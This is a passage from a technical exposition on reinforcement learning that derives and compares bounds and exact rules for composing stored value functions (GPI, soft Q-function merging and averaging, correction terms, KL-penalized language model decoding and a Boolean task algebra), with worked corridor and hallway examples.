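The test distinguishes the two worlds. In the poor world, the residual is zero everywhere, so the agent can prove that GPI is optimal without using a ceiling on the return. The proof also works if the third loop gives (0.8, 0.8) once and (0.3, 0.3) afterwards, a case that caused a false alarm when the agent used the ceiling. In the rich world, the lower limit proves that some policy has a return of at least 7.2, while GPI's return is 5, which is much stronger evidence than a wide bracket.

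The upper limit of 31.5 is no use, since no policy can earn more than 8. It comes from 7.2 + 0.9 × 2.7/0.1, which counts the residual of 2.7 again at every future step, even though the agent can take C only once.

The version for ordinary rewards shows more clearly why the bound is loose. It subtracts the state's best value V(s) instead of Q(s, a), so the residual is r + γV(s′) − V(s). This is potential shaping with V as the potential, and the true gap V* − V is the largest discounted sum of these residuals that any policy can collect. In the rich world, the best policy collects 7.2 − 5 = 2.2 at the start and nothing afterwards, so the gap is 2.2. The bound replaces this sum with 2.2/(1 − γ) = 22, as if the policy collected 2.2 at every step, which gives an upper limit of 27.

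However, this version has a poor lower limit, because every inferior action has a negative residual even when V is optimal. In the rich hallway, entering the A loop instead of the third loop has a residual of 5 − 8 = −3, which brings the lower limit for C down to −19.8. An agent can avoid the problem by taking its upper limit from V and its lower limit from Q.

Counting each residual only as often as it can occur would also tighten the upper limit. *CC-AOS* (2026) does this for problems with a fixed number of steps in which the agent decides at each step whether to stop. The value error is then at most the sum of each step's largest residual. In the rich world, this method would count 2.7 once and give the correct value of 7.2 for C. For continuous-time control, *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (2026) instead limits the residual in each state to a fraction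 of the running cost there. The analogous condition for rewards would limit the V-based residual to, say, 5 percent of the reward at every step, which would keep the gap within 5 percent of the optimal value. Action C fails this condition because it has a positive residual and no reward.

A simpler way to tighten the upper limit here is to look one step ahead from both ends of the bracket given by the stored values. If an estimate is at least Q* everywhere, so is its looked-ahead version. The stored values put C between 4.5 and 9. In the rich hallway, the upper limit for entering the third loop is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 8 = 8, and for either of the other loops it is 5. The new upper limit for C is therefore 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, the same as the new lower limit. In the poor world, both limits become 4.5. One look-ahead makes the two limits equal in both worlds, without the factor of 1/(1 − γ). Singh and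 Cohn used this refinement to eliminate actions. In larger environments, bringing the limits together may take many steps.

### Which composition rules give bounds

Q_max is one way to combine library values, but an agent might also add them, take their minimum or change their signs. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, asked when such a rule bounds the new task's optimal value. They define the new task by applying a function f to the library's rewards, and estimate its optimal value by applying the same f to the library's optimal values.

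| Reward on the new task, at each step | Limit on the optimal value |
|---|---|
| Largest of the library rewards ("or") | At least the largest library value |
| Smallest of the library rewards ("and") | At most the smallest library value |
| A library reward with its sign reversed ("not") | At least the library value with its sign reversed |
| Sum with non-negative weights | At most the same sum of library values |

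The limit for "or" holds because a library policy earns at least as much on the new task as on its own. The limit for "and" holds because no policy can earn more on the new task than it would on any one of the library tasks. The limit for sums is again Nemecek and Parr's upper limit.

The general theorem gives a lower limit when f meets three conditions, each of which moves f past one operation in the look-ahead formula:

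- Applying f to the best value in a state gives no more than the best value after applying f. This moves f past the choice of action.
- f is convex, which moves it past the average over next states.
- f(x + y) ≤ f(x) + f(y) and f(γx) ≤ γf(x), which together move it past the addition of the reward and the discounted future.

Reversing all three conditions gives an upper bound instead. The convexity condition is unnecessary if each action has only one possible outcome. In tests on a small maze, the estimates were also closer to the true values when actions usually had their intended outcomes.

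These rules give a bound on one side without any training on the new task. To get the other side, Adamczyk and colleagues add or subtract a correction, the optimal value function of an auxiliary task. The reward in that task is the Bellman residual of the composed estimate, with its sign reversed for rules that give an upper bound. Learning the correction takes further training, but the correction cannot exceed the largest residual divided by 1 − γ. Using that maximum instead avoids the training but gives the residual bound again, which is just as loose as before.

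They also bound the loss from acting on the composed estimate, using a second auxiliary task that accumulates the correction from the first. Replacing the correction with its simple limit gives a loss bound that grows with 1/(1 − γ)². The bound (M − m)/(1 − γ) is tighter and applies to all the rules in the table. With γ = 0.99 and a largest residual of 0.1, the tighter bound is 10 instead of 990.

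### Clipping values during training

The experiments in both 2023 papers used the bounds to speed up learning, not to issue warnings. While learning the new task, an agent keeps its estimate Q between the lower and upper bounds. Adamczyk and colleagues call this clipping, and Adamczyk, Tiomkin and Kulkarni proved that it does not change the values that exact updates converge to. Hard clipping replaces any value outside the bounds with the nearest bound. Soft clipping adds the size of the violation to the error that the network learns to minimize.

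In the test of composition rules, an agent on a 6 × 6 grid first learned one task with rewards along the left side and another with rewards along the bottom. It then trained a new network on the "or" of the two tasks, with the larger of the two old values as a lower limit. Over 50 trials for each method, soft clipping eliminated violations fastest, and fewer violations generally went with higher reward.

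The exception was a version of the agent that clipped its values only when choosing actions in evaluation. It earned high rewards, but long after its performance had levelled off, its network still violated the limit about as often as one trained without clipping. Either of the old policies was enough to do well on this task, so the clipped values led to good actions even though the network's own values were wrong. Adamczyk and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring violations as well as reward.

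The experiments with the residual bound needed no library because the agent computed limits from its own current estimate. In a maze where only half of the moves went in the intended direction, clipping made the values converge faster, and the estimates that fell outside the limits were mostly too high. In MountainCar, a standard task in which an underpowered car must build momentum to climb a hill, clipping made training faster and more stable over 20 random starts. Violations decreased as performance improved.

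*Boosting Soft Q-Learning by Bounding*, a follow-up by Adamczyk, Tiomkin and colleagues (2024), compared agents that knew the exact probabilities and rewards of random 7 × 7 mazes with agents that had to estimate them. Keeping the tightest limits computed so far consistently sped up learning with the exact model, but made the values collapse to wrong ones with an estimated model. A limit that is slightly too tight excludes the true value, and an agent that always keeps the tightest limit never discards the wrong one. A monitor that combines limits over time would have the same problem.

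The follow-up also shows that an agent's values can be badly wrong without violating any limits. When the initial values were far from zero, the large residuals made the limits so wide that no value fell outside them. A monitor should therefore track the residuals as well as count violations.

### What the agent has to know

The agent already has most of what it needs to calculate the residual. The reward is φ·w, and the stored successor features give the value of each library policy in any state. The agent also needs a way to predict where each action leads, which GPI does not require.

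Observing transitions during operation does not reveal the failure, and neither does observing rewards. GPI enters the A or B loop, where every residual is zero in both worlds. The only informative transition is from C to the hallway, and the agent never makes it. To detect the failure, the agent needs a model of the environment or a record of that transition from training.

The library's value functions may already contain part of a transition model. *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions* (Adamczyk, 2025) rearranges the equation for a policy's value to get V(s′) = (Q(s, a) − r(s, a))/γ. If each action has one outcome and the agent knows the reward, it can calculate the next state's value and look for a state with that value. Several states may match, but each additional value function can rule some out. In a small test environment with nearly exact values, the method identified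 the next state correctly every time. For learned values, the paper's theorem requires the error to be less than about a quarter of the smallest difference in value between two states.

The method fails at the transition that matters in the rich world. The policy for (1, 0) gives C a value of 9 on its own task, so the next state must be worth 9/0.9 = 10. The start state, the hallway and the A loop all have this value. The policy for (0, 1) rules out the A loop, but each policy's successor features are the same at the start as in the hallway. The agent therefore can't tell whether C leads to the hallway, with a residual of 2.7, or back to the start, with a residual of zero. Adding the optimal policy for (0.6, 0.4) to the library would let the agent tell them apart, but GPI would then already be optimal on the new task.

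Random outcomes can also produce large errors on single transitions when the value is correct. Suppose an action gives no reward and leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0. With γ = 0.9, its correct value is 4.5 and its residual is zero, but a single transition gives an error of either 9 − 4.5 = 4.5 or 0 − 4.5 = −4.5. *Optimal Value Inference for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise distinguishes the error on one transition, which includes chance, from its average, which is the true residual. An agent that takes the largest single error as M will use 4.5 instead of zero, and its upper limit for this action will be 45. Squaring the errors before averaging them doesn't help, because the positive and negative errors no longer cancel.

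Averaging repeated transitions from the same state and action removes the bias, but it takes a lot of data. Adamczyk and colleagues use a standard inequality to calculate how much. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, about 18,000 transitions are enough to estimate the average value of the next state to within 1, with 95 percent confidence. An error of 1 in that estimate can shift the upper limit by 99. Reducing that shift to 1 takes about 180 million transitions for each state and action. For a fixed accuracy, this number grows with 1/(1 − γ)⁴. Zurek and Chen (2026) proved in *Bellman Residual Bracketing* that the number needed to compute a near-optimal policy from sampled transitions grows only with 1/(1 − γ)³. So as γ approaches 1, the data needed to test old values this way grows faster than the data needed to solve the new task.

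### States the agent has not checked

The upper limit depends on the largest residual over all states and actions, which a sample of visited states can't establish. Even checking every action in the current state isn't enough. Suppose a second hallway separates the first one from the third loop in the rich world, and both hallways also have entrances to the A and B loops. The best stored value in the first hallway is now 5, so C has a looked-ahead value of 4.5 and a residual of zero. Every action at the start passes the test, but the third loop is still worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 8 = 6.48 from there, compared with the 5 that GPI earns. The residual of 2.7 is now in the first hallway, and the agent would find it only by checking one step farther.

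In continuous environments, the agent can extend its checks to nearby states if it knows how quickly the residual can change. Adamczyk and colleagues give the number of uniformly drawn samples needed to estimate the largest residual this way. If the residual could change by up to 100 times the allowed error across the whole space, the agent would need about 30,000 samples in two dimensions and 300 million in four. The guarantee also covers only the region between the sampled points. In experiments with neural networks, Adamczyk and colleagues instead used the largest residual in each training batch, which is practical but only estimates the limit.

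*Approximate Dynamic Programming with Basis Function Learning* (2026) derives an error bound with a separate term for the time a policy spends outside the set of states where the method controls the residual. This term is usually the largest, and more computation on the controlled states does not reduce it. A runtime monitor could report both the residuals it found and how much of the planned route it has checked. A low residual would then be reassuring only about the part of the environment that the agent has examined.

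## Adding and merging soft Q-functions: when the result is exact and when it is only bounded

A look-ahead test of composed values requires the agent to know where its actions lead. For some composition rules, a theorem guarantees that the composed values would pass this test, so a warning system would only have to check the theorem's conditions. The best-known theorems of this kind apply to agents that are penalized for departing from a fixed policy.

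### Soft values and temperature

Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning replaces the usual return with

E[ Σ γ^t · ( r_t − τ log( π(a_t|s_t) / π₀(a_t|s_t) ) ) ].

Here π₀ is a reference policy, which assigns a probability to every action, and the temperature τ controls the size of the penalty for departing from it. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If π₀ chooses uniformly at random, the penalty has the same effect as an entropy bonus.

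The soft Q-function Q(s, a) is the highest attainable value of this objective after taking action a in state s. It satisfies

V(s) = τ log Σ_a π₀(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/τ),

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)],

and the optimal policy is π(a|s) = π₀(a|s) exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/τ). The expression for V, known as a log-sum-exp, is a smoothed maximum. Suppose two actions are worth 5 and 4.5 and the reference policy picks each half the time. At τ = 1, the agent takes the better action 62 percent of the time and the state is worth 4.78. At τ = 0.1, it does so 99.3 percent of the time and the state is worth 4.93. As τ approaches 0, soft values become ordinary values.

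### "Do X or Y": a rule with no error

Van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2018), in *Will it Blend?*, proved that one way of merging soft Q-functions is exact. In their setting, every episode finishes in one of a set of end states, and the library tasks differ only in the final reward rₖ(g) they give in each end state g. Choose non-negative weights wₖ that add up to 1, and let the new task's final reward be

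r(g) = τ log Σₖ wₖ exp(rₖ(g)/τ).

The new task's optimal soft Q-function is then the same combination of the old ones:

Q(s, a) = τ log Σₖ wₖ exp(Qₖ(s, a)/τ).

At a low temperature, the new final reward is close to the largest of the old ones, so the agent is rewarded for reaching any of the library's goals.

The proof works with Z = exp(Q/τ). Without discounting, and with a single possible next state s′, the equations for Q and V combine into

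Z(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)/τ) · Σ_a′ π₀(a′|s′) Z(s′, a′).

This equation is linear in Z. Outside the end states, the factor exp(r/τ) is the same for every task, so a weighted sum of the library's Z functions also satisfies the equation. In an end state, Zₖ equals exp(rₖ/τ), and the weighted sum equals the value set by the new task's final reward. Under the paper's assumptions, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the weighted sum must be the new task's Z. Taking logarithms gives the theorem.

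Van Niekerk and colleagues credit the idea to Emanuel Todorov, who proved in 2009 that optimal values compose this way in a class of problems whose equations are linear. His version needed known dynamics and a table of states, while theirs works with values a neural network learns from experience.

Each condition has a job in the proof, so the proof also serves as a checklist:

| Condition | What goes wrong without it |
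|---|---|
| Every action has one possible outcome | An average over next states ends up inside the exponential, and the equation is no longer linear |
| Later rewards count in full (γ = 1) | Discounting raises the sum on the right to the power γ |
| All tasks end in the same states | The library's end values cannot be added state by state |
| Library rewards differ only in end states | The factor exp(r/τ) differs from task to task |
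| The new final reward has the log-sum-exp form | The sum starts from the wrong end values |
| All tasks share τ and π₀ | The library's equations have different coefficients |

The stored Q-functions must also be optimal for their own tasks. An agent can check most of the listed conditions from the task descriptions before it acts, but it has to learn from experience whether outcomes in the environment are random.

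When outcomes are random, the rule can underestimate the value of an action on the merged task. Suppose an action leads to goal A or goal B with equal probability, task A gives 1 at A and 0 at B, and task B does the reverse. The action is worth 0.5 on each task, so the rule gives it 0.5 on the merged task. At a temperature near 0, its true value is 1, because either goal will do. Random outcomes never make the estimate too high. Because log-sum-exp is convex, the merged estimate has a nonnegative Bellman residual, which makes it a lower bound on the optimum. Discounting also makes the estimate too low, provided the weights add up to 1. An agent that wrongly assumes deterministic outcomes or no discounting will undervalue the merged task, but it can still trust the merged value as a lower bound.

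### Fitting the final rewards

The condition on the reward's form is the most likely to fail. The agent can test it with a fit like the one for task vectors, by looking for non-negative weights wₖ that make Σ wₖ exp(rₖ(g)/τ) equal exp(r(g)/τ) in every end state g.

Adamczyk and colleagues, in their work on two-sided bounds, made this fit easier by proving that the weights do not have to add up to 1. They derived the same linear equation by working out when the Bellman residual of a merged estimate is zero everywhere. Even tiny examples can need this extra freedom. With the earlier tasks for goals A and B at τ = 1, a new task that gives 1 at A and 0.5 at B needs weights of about 0.90 and 0.28. These add up to about 1.17, so only the extended theorem covers the task. They leave open whether any exact rule of this kind exists for random outcomes.

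If the fit is imperfect, the loss is still bounded. Let δ be the largest difference between the intended and the fitted final reward. An episode collects only one final reward, so any policy's values on the two tasks differ by at most δ, and the optimal policy for the fitted task loses at most 2δ on the intended one. This bound does not have the factor of 1/(1 − γ) that appeared in the earlier residual bound.

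We can treat each loop in the rich and poor worlds as an end state whose final reward is the loop's value. At zero temperature, merging the two library tasks gives a task worth 10 in the A loop, 10 in the B loop, and 8 or 3 in the third, depending on the world. The merged values at the start are 10, 10 and 9, which are correct in both worlds. But the task (0.5, 0.5) is worth 5 in the A and B loops, and no weights at any temperature reproduce both that and the value of the third loop. The check therefore fails in both worlds, even though GPI is optimal in the poor one, so an agent whose check fails has no guarantee but may still lose nothing.

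At zero temperature, the merged Q-function is the largest of the library's Q-functions, and the weights have no effect. This resembles the GPI score, but GPI evaluates old policies on the new task, whereas the merging rule uses each policy's value on its own task. The discounting condition also no longer applies in this limit, because multiplying by γ does not change which value is largest.

Van Niekerk and colleagues tested the rule in a small video game with six objects in two shapes and three colours. The reward was −0.1 for each step and 1 for collecting the correct object. They trained two networks on images of the screen, one to collect purple objects and one to collect blue ones, and took the larger of the two values. The agent then walked the shortest path to the nearest object of either colour, with no further training. Strictly, the game breaks a condition, because collecting a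 blue object does not end the "purple" task. This does not affect the result here, since the shortest path to the nearest target never crosses another target.

### "Do X and Y": averaging overestimates

Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018) argue in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* that tasks requiring a robot to meet two goals together, such as stacking a block and avoiding an obstacle, are far more useful than tasks requiring either one. They define the combined task's reward as the average of two library rewards, r = ½(r₁ + r₂), and estimate its soft Q-function as Q̄ = ½(Q₁ + Q₂).

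The average assumes that the agent can earn both optimal returns at once, so it is never too low. How far it can be too high depends on how much the two policies disagree. Let

d(s) = −log Σ_a √(π₁(a|s) · π₂(a|s)).

This is zero when the policies are identical in state s and infinite when they have no action in common. It is half the Rényi divergence of order ½, which is the measure Haarnoja and colleagues use. At τ = 1, their lemma is

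Q̄(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, a) ≥ Q̄(s, a) − C(s, a), where C(s, a) = γ · E[2d(s′) + max over a′ of C(s′, a′)].

C is a kind of optimal value for an imaginary opponent who steers towards states where the policies disagree. The proof in the paper's appendix has d(s′) where the statement has 2d(s′), so the published bound is valid but twice as large as it needs to be.

A second theorem limits the loss from acting on the average. The composed policy's value is at least Q*(s, a) − D(s, a), where D(s, a) = γ · E[C(s′, a′) + D(s′, a′)] and a′ follows the composed policy. (Van Niekerk and colleagues restate this with a minus sign before the second D. The original's plus sign is correct, since later losses add to earlier ones.)

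Haarnoja and colleagues call the bound "likely quite loose", and a small calculation confirms it. Suppose there are two actions, and in every state one policy chooses the first with probability 0.9 while the other chooses the second with probability 0.9. Then d = −log 0.6 = 0.51. With γ = 0.9, C is 9.2 and D is 83. With γ = 0.99, C is 101 and D is about 10,000.

### A smaller limit that the agent can add up as it acts

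A more direct argument avoids most of this looseness. Write V̄ for the average of the two library policies' soft values. Substituting the formula for the optimal policies into the log-sum-exp of Q̄ gives V̄(s) − τd(s). In other words, each state costs the composed policy τd(s) compared with the optimistic average. Adding these costs along its path s₀, s₁, s₂, … gives its value exactly:

V^π(s₀) = V̄(s₀) − τ · E[d(s₀) + γd(s₁) + γ²d(s₂) + …].

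The optimum is at most V̄(s₀) − τd(s₀), because Q̄ is never too low. Subtracting,

V*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) ≤ τ · E[γd(s₁) + γ²d(s₂) + …].

In the 90-to-10 example, this limit is 4.6 with γ = 0.9 and 51 with γ = 0.99. The limit grows with 1/(1 − γ), while D grows with 1/(1 − γ)².

This limit also suits a runtime monitor, because the agent can compute d in its current state from the action probabilities of the two stored policies, without a model of the environment, reward features or new learning. It can keep a running total, but the total over one path is only a sample of the expected value in the formula. The agent also detects a disagreement between the policies only when it reaches the state where they disagree.

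### Averaging on robots

In simulation, Haarnoja and colleagues trained a robot arm to push a cylinder to a chosen horizontal position and, separately, to a chosen vertical one. They then averaged the two Q-functions to push the cylinder to a point defined by both positions. They also tested two methods without an entropy term: DDPG, which learns a deterministic policy, and NAF, which restricts Q to a quadratic function of the action. The table shows the mean distance from the cylinder to the target, first for training directly on the combined task and then for averaging.

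| Target | Soft Q-learning | DDPG | NAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | 0.11, 0.11 | 0.24, 0.19 | 0.17, 0.16 |
| Bottom middle | 0.12, 0.09 | 0.14, 0.12 | 0.34, 0.02 |
| Bottom right | 0.18, 0.15 | 0.14, 0.09 | 0.15, 0.43 |

Averaging was at least as accurate as direct training in eight of the nine comparisons. The DDPG column shows a problem with using divergence as an alarm. Two different deterministic policies have infinite divergence, so the alarm would have gone off immediately, even though their averages worked well.

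The team also trained a real Sawyer arm to stack Lego blocks and to avoid an obstacle. With the obstacle in place, they ran each policy ten times. The avoidance policy never stacked the blocks. The stacking policy hit the obstacle every time but still stacked the blocks in three trials. The combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks in all ten.

These cases are favourable because the two policies rarely conflict. A policy that pushes the cylinder to a given horizontal position can leave it at any vertical position. In the video game, van Niekerk and colleagues averaged the values for "blue" and "square" to make the agent collect the blue square. The result was a good approximation, but the averaged values had false peaks at other objects, and the agent behaved suboptimally near beige squares.

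### The exact correction

Hunt and colleagues found the amount by which averaging overestimates. For a reward br₁ + (1 − b)r₂ with b between 0 and 1,

Q* = bQ₁ + (1 − b)Q₂ − C_b,

C_b(s, a) = −τγ · E[ log Σ_a′ π₁(a′|s′)^b · π₂(a′|s′)^(1−b) · exp(−C_b(s′, a′)/τ) ].

The equation differs from the lemma in how it treats future actions. Haarnoja and colleagues assume the worst next action, while Hunt and colleagues weight each action by how acceptable it is to both policies and how much conflict it leads to. This weighting makes the result exact. The result also allows random outcomes, discounting and rewards that differ anywhere, so almost none of the conditions on the checklist for "X or Y" apply. The library policies still have to be optimal for their own tasks, and the weights have to be non-negative and add up to 1. A version for any number of policies has the same form.

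They compared the corrected average with the plain average and with GPI on an 8 × 8 grid. When one task rewarded the left side and the other the right, averaging failed to commit to either, while GPI did well. When the tasks rewarded the left and the top, averaging headed for the corner that satisfied both, but GPI did so inconsistently. On the "tricky" layout, GPI performed poorly and averaging failed. The corrected average was optimal in all three cases.

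The two rules fail in different places because they use opposite ends of the same bracket. At zero temperature, the average is the upper limit that Nemecek and Parr compute from stored optimal values, and the GPI score is the lower limit. The rich and poor worlds show the effect:

| | Rich world | Poor world |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged scores for A, B and C | 5, 5, 9 | 5, 5, 9 |
| Return from averaging | 7.2 | 4.5 |
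| Return from GPI | 5 | 5 |
| Optimal return | 7.2 | 5 |
| Correction for C | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| Corrected score for C | 7.2 | 4.5 |

Each library policy could earn 9 on its own task by going through the hallway, so the average for C is 9 in both worlds and the agent takes C. It then finds the third loop and earns the optimal return if the hallway is rich, but has to take the A or B loop one step late if the hallway is poor. With the correction, the agent chooses correctly in both worlds.

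Averaging loses only 0.5 here, but it can lose all the reward. If the hallway also had an action that gave no reward and left the agent where it was, each library policy could still earn 9 after waiting one step. Waiting would therefore have an averaged score of 9, more than any loop offers, so the agent would wait forever in both worlds and earn nothing. In Hunt and colleagues' experiments, a simulated ant with two incompatible goals had a similar problem and ended up between them.

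The correction, like the running total of d, is a warning about averaging. It would be a misleading alarm for an agent that uses GPI, because it is larger in the poor world, where GPI is optimal, than in the rich world, where GPI loses 2.2. A large correction means that the tasks conflict, and following one old policy is then often the best available choice.

### Does the correction survive at zero temperature?

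Nemecek and Parr object to using Hunt and colleagues' theorem for ordinary Q-functions. Suppose the theorem's equation held at zero temperature with a nonzero correction. Multiplying every reward by a constant k > 1 would multiply all the optimal Q-functions by k but leave the optimal policies unchanged. The correction depends only on the policies, so it would also stay the same, and the equation would no longer hold.

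The weak point is the claim about the correction. The correction contains τ log π(a|s), which equals Q(s, a) − V(s), apart from a constant multiple of τ, when the reference policy is uniform. As τ approaches 0, the probability of an inferior action vanishes, but τ log π(a|s) approaches the amount by which the action is inferior, and that amount grows with k. In the rich world, doubling every reward doubles the correction from 1.8 to 3.6, and the equation still holds.

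The limit of the correction at zero temperature is

C(s, a) = γ · E[ V̄(s′) − max over a′ of (Q̄(s′, a′) − C(s′, a′)) ].

The objection does show that an agent needs the Q-functions to compute the correction. Deterministic policies alone are not enough, because they record which action is best but not by how much. Adamczyk and colleagues later gave a correction that applies directly to ordinary Q-functions, and presented it as an answer to Nemecek and Parr's question about composing solutions without entropy. Nemecek and Parr's upper limit has a separate proof and doesn't depend on how the objection is resolved.

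### Computing the correction without learning the new task

An agent that knows Q̄ and the exact correction can compute Q*, so the correction contains as much information as the solution to the new task. Nemecek and Parr point out that learning the correction is "not necessarily any easier" than learning the new Q-function.

Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022) made the equivalence explicit in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*. Their theorem covers any bounded function f of the library's rewards. The agent applies f to the stored Q-functions and adds a correction, which is the optimal soft Q-function of an auxiliary task like the one used earlier to bound composed values. That task's reference policy is the one that the composed estimate implies. The correction of Hunt and colleagues is a special case with the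 sign reversed. A similar theorem covers a change in dynamics, such as a floor that becomes slippery. In that case, the auxiliary task's reward is the discounted change in the expected old value of the next state.

Learning the correction can still be worthwhile. In a spiral maze with known dynamics, the correction for an "or" task converged much faster than the task's own Q-function. An agent can also learn the correction from stored experience, before anyone assigns the new task. Hunt and colleagues trained a network that takes b as an input, so one network covers every mixture of the same two tasks. They did not need to record the rewards of all tasks during training. But each pair of policies needs its own network, so a library of 12 policies would need 66 networks to cover every pair, and none of them would cover a mixture of three tasks.

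They also tried a shortcut that learns the correction only for b = ½ and multiplies it by 4b(1 − b) for other mixtures (0.36 for b = 0.9). The formula would be right if both policies were bell curves of equal width and the correction were the same for every action, which is rarely true. The shortcut still did almost as well as the full correction in every continuous control task except the one with a point mass, where it worked when GPI's lower limit stopped the values from falling too far.

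A partial calculation of the correction may be enough for a warning. If the agent starts with a correction of zero and applies the equation repeatedly, the correction can only grow towards its true value, so the agent can stop at any time and still have a valid upper limit on the new task's optimal value. At zero temperature, each application is the same as one look-ahead from the upper end of the bracket, so it also requires the agent to know the next states. A network trained to approximate the correction may overestimate it, which would make the limit invalid.

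### Language models with a KL penalty

Developers often tune language models on nearly the objective defined above. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and an action adds one token (a word or part of a word). A reward model scores the finished response, and the KL penalty discourages departures from the model before tuning.

This setting meets much of the checklist for "X or Y". Adding a token has only one outcome, the reward arrives at the end-of-text token, and developers can leave out discounting. Models tuned from the same starting model with the same penalty share π₀ and τ. The setting no longer meets all of these conditions if a reward model scores intermediate steps, if the models start from different versions, or if the text includes user replies or tool results, whose content is uncertain.

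When the conditions hold, the exact "X or Y" rule is to pick one model at the start, with probability proportional to wₖ exp(Vₖ/τ), where Vₖ is that model's soft value at the prompt, and use it to generate the whole response. Mixing the models token by token gives the same result only if the proportions change as the response is generated. Suppose two models start with equal shares, and the first token has probability 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other. Their shares for the second token must then be 0.9 and 0.1. A decoder that keeps both shares at 0.5 can start a response in one model's style and finish it in the other's.

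Vₖ is still missing. A tuned model outputs probabilities that depend on Q − V, so V cannot be determined from them alone. The system could estimate Vₖ by sampling responses from the starting model and averaging exp(reward/τ). But with τ = 0.1, a response that scores 1 point higher counts 22,026 times as much, so a few rare responses can dominate the average.

For "X and Y", a decoder can apply the averaging rule of Haarnoja and colleagues by multiplying the two models' probabilities for each token, taking the square root and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The exact solution rescales only once, over complete responses. Rescaling at every token makes a response too likely by a factor that grows with exp(Σd), summed over its tokens. If d averages 0.01 over 500 tokens, the sum is 5, and the response gains a factor of 148 over one on which the models agree completely. If such responses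 are typical and τ = 0.1, the limit derived above implies an expected loss of at most about 0.5 reward points. The decoder already has every probability it needs to calculate d, so this warning takes almost no extra computation.

A tuned model is seldom optimal for the reward its developers chose, but it is optimal for some final reward, namely τ log(πₖ(y)/π₀(y)) for a response y, plus a constant for each prompt. Both composition rules combine these implied rewards. If two reward models overrate confident answers, the tuned models may agree on every token of a confident mistake, in which case d stays at zero.

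## Combining goals with and, or and not: the conditions of the Boolean task algebra

Averaging the rewards of two tasks is an imperfect way to express "X and Y", because a goal that satisfies only one task still earns half the reward. For example, a blue circle should earn no reward when someone asks for an object that is both blue and square. *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) gives exact rules for "and", "or" and "not" in tasks where the agent has to reach a goal. Like the log-sum-exp rule for "X or Y", they hold only under certain conditions, which an agent could check before using the rules.

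### Why the smaller of two values misleads the agent

Suppose an agent starts in a corridor. A junction is one step to the left, and from there one more step leads to goal g1, goal g2 or back to the start. To the right, a one-way passage leads to goal g3 in five steps. Goal g1 satisfies only task 1, g2 satisfies only task 2, and g3 satisfies both. Each step reduces the return by 0.1. The episode ends at the first goal the agent enters, with a reward of 1 if that goal satisfies the task and 0 if it doesn't. There is no discounting.

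A natural rule for "task 1 and task 2" is to give each action the smaller of its two stored values:

| Place and action | Task 1 | Task 2 | Smaller value | True value for "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, go left | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Start, go right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Junction, enter g1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Junction, enter g2 | −0.1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Junction, turn back | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

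The agent goes left because that action has a value of 0.8. At the junction, going to either goal has a value of −0.1 and turning back has a value of 0.7, so it turns back. At the start it goes left again. It moves back and forth between the two places forever and loses 0.1 on every step, although it could have earned 0.5 by going right.

Adamczyk and colleagues proved that the smaller value is still a valid upper limit on the true value. However, a plain value gives only the return from the best goal for its own task, so the agent cannot tell from the two values of 0.8 at the start that they refer to different goals. "Or" does not have this problem, because the best goal for "task 1 or task 2" is always the best goal for one of the two tasks.

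This failure is easy to notice during operation, unlike the one in the rich world. The step left has a reward of −0.1, so if going left were really worth 0.8, the junction would have to be worth 0.9. When the agent arrives, its best score there is 0.7. A monitor that computes the Bellman residual of each step taken would get −0.2 on the first step, and it needs no model of the environment.

### Scoring each goal separately

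Nangue Tasse and colleagues solve the problem with an extended Q-function, Q̄(s, g, a), which takes a goal g as an extra input. It gives the return for taking action a in state s and then acting optimally to reach g. The reward is the task's usual reward, except that the agent receives a large penalty if it ends the episode at a goal other than g. The maximum of Q̄(s, g, a) over all goals g is the ordinary action-value.

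In the corridor, the best extended values at the start are:

| Goal | Task 1 | Task 2 | Smaller value | First step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 | Left |
| g2 | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | Left |
| g3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Right |

The agent now takes the minimum for each goal and then the maximum over goals. That maximum is 0.5, for g3, so the agent goes right. The plain rule took the maximum over goals for each task first and then the minimum over tasks, which discarded the information about which goal each value belonged to.

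An agent can learn all these values from one stream of experience. It keeps a list of the goals it has reached so far and uses every transition to update the values for all of them.

### The theorem and why it holds

The composed values are exactly optimal if the library and the new task meet these conditions:

- As for the log-sum-exp rule, every action has one possible outcome, there is no discounting, and the tasks share everything except their rewards in the goal states.
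- A policy that never reaches a goal has a value of minus infinity.
- The penalty for ending at the wrong goal is no higher than the lowest reward, and its size is at least D times the range of rewards. D is the largest number of steps the agent might need to get from one state to another by the fastest route.
- The stored extended Q-functions are optimal for their own tasks.

The rules use two special tasks. The universal task U gives the highest final reward at every goal, and the empty task ∅ gives the lowest.

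| Operator | Final reward of the new task | Extended Q-function of the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 or task 2 | max(r₁, r₂) | max(Q̄₁, Q̄₂) |
| Task 1 and task 2 | min(r₁, r₂) | min(Q̄₁, Q̄₂) |
| Not task 1 | r_U + r_∅ − r₁ | Q̄_U + Q̄_∅ − Q̄₁ |

The proof starts with the penalty. It is so large that an agent heading for g never gains by stopping at another goal, so the optimal policy for g always reaches g if it can. The rewards along the way are the same in every task, so the best route to g is also the same. Therefore

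Q̄(s, g, a) = G(s, g, a) + r(g),

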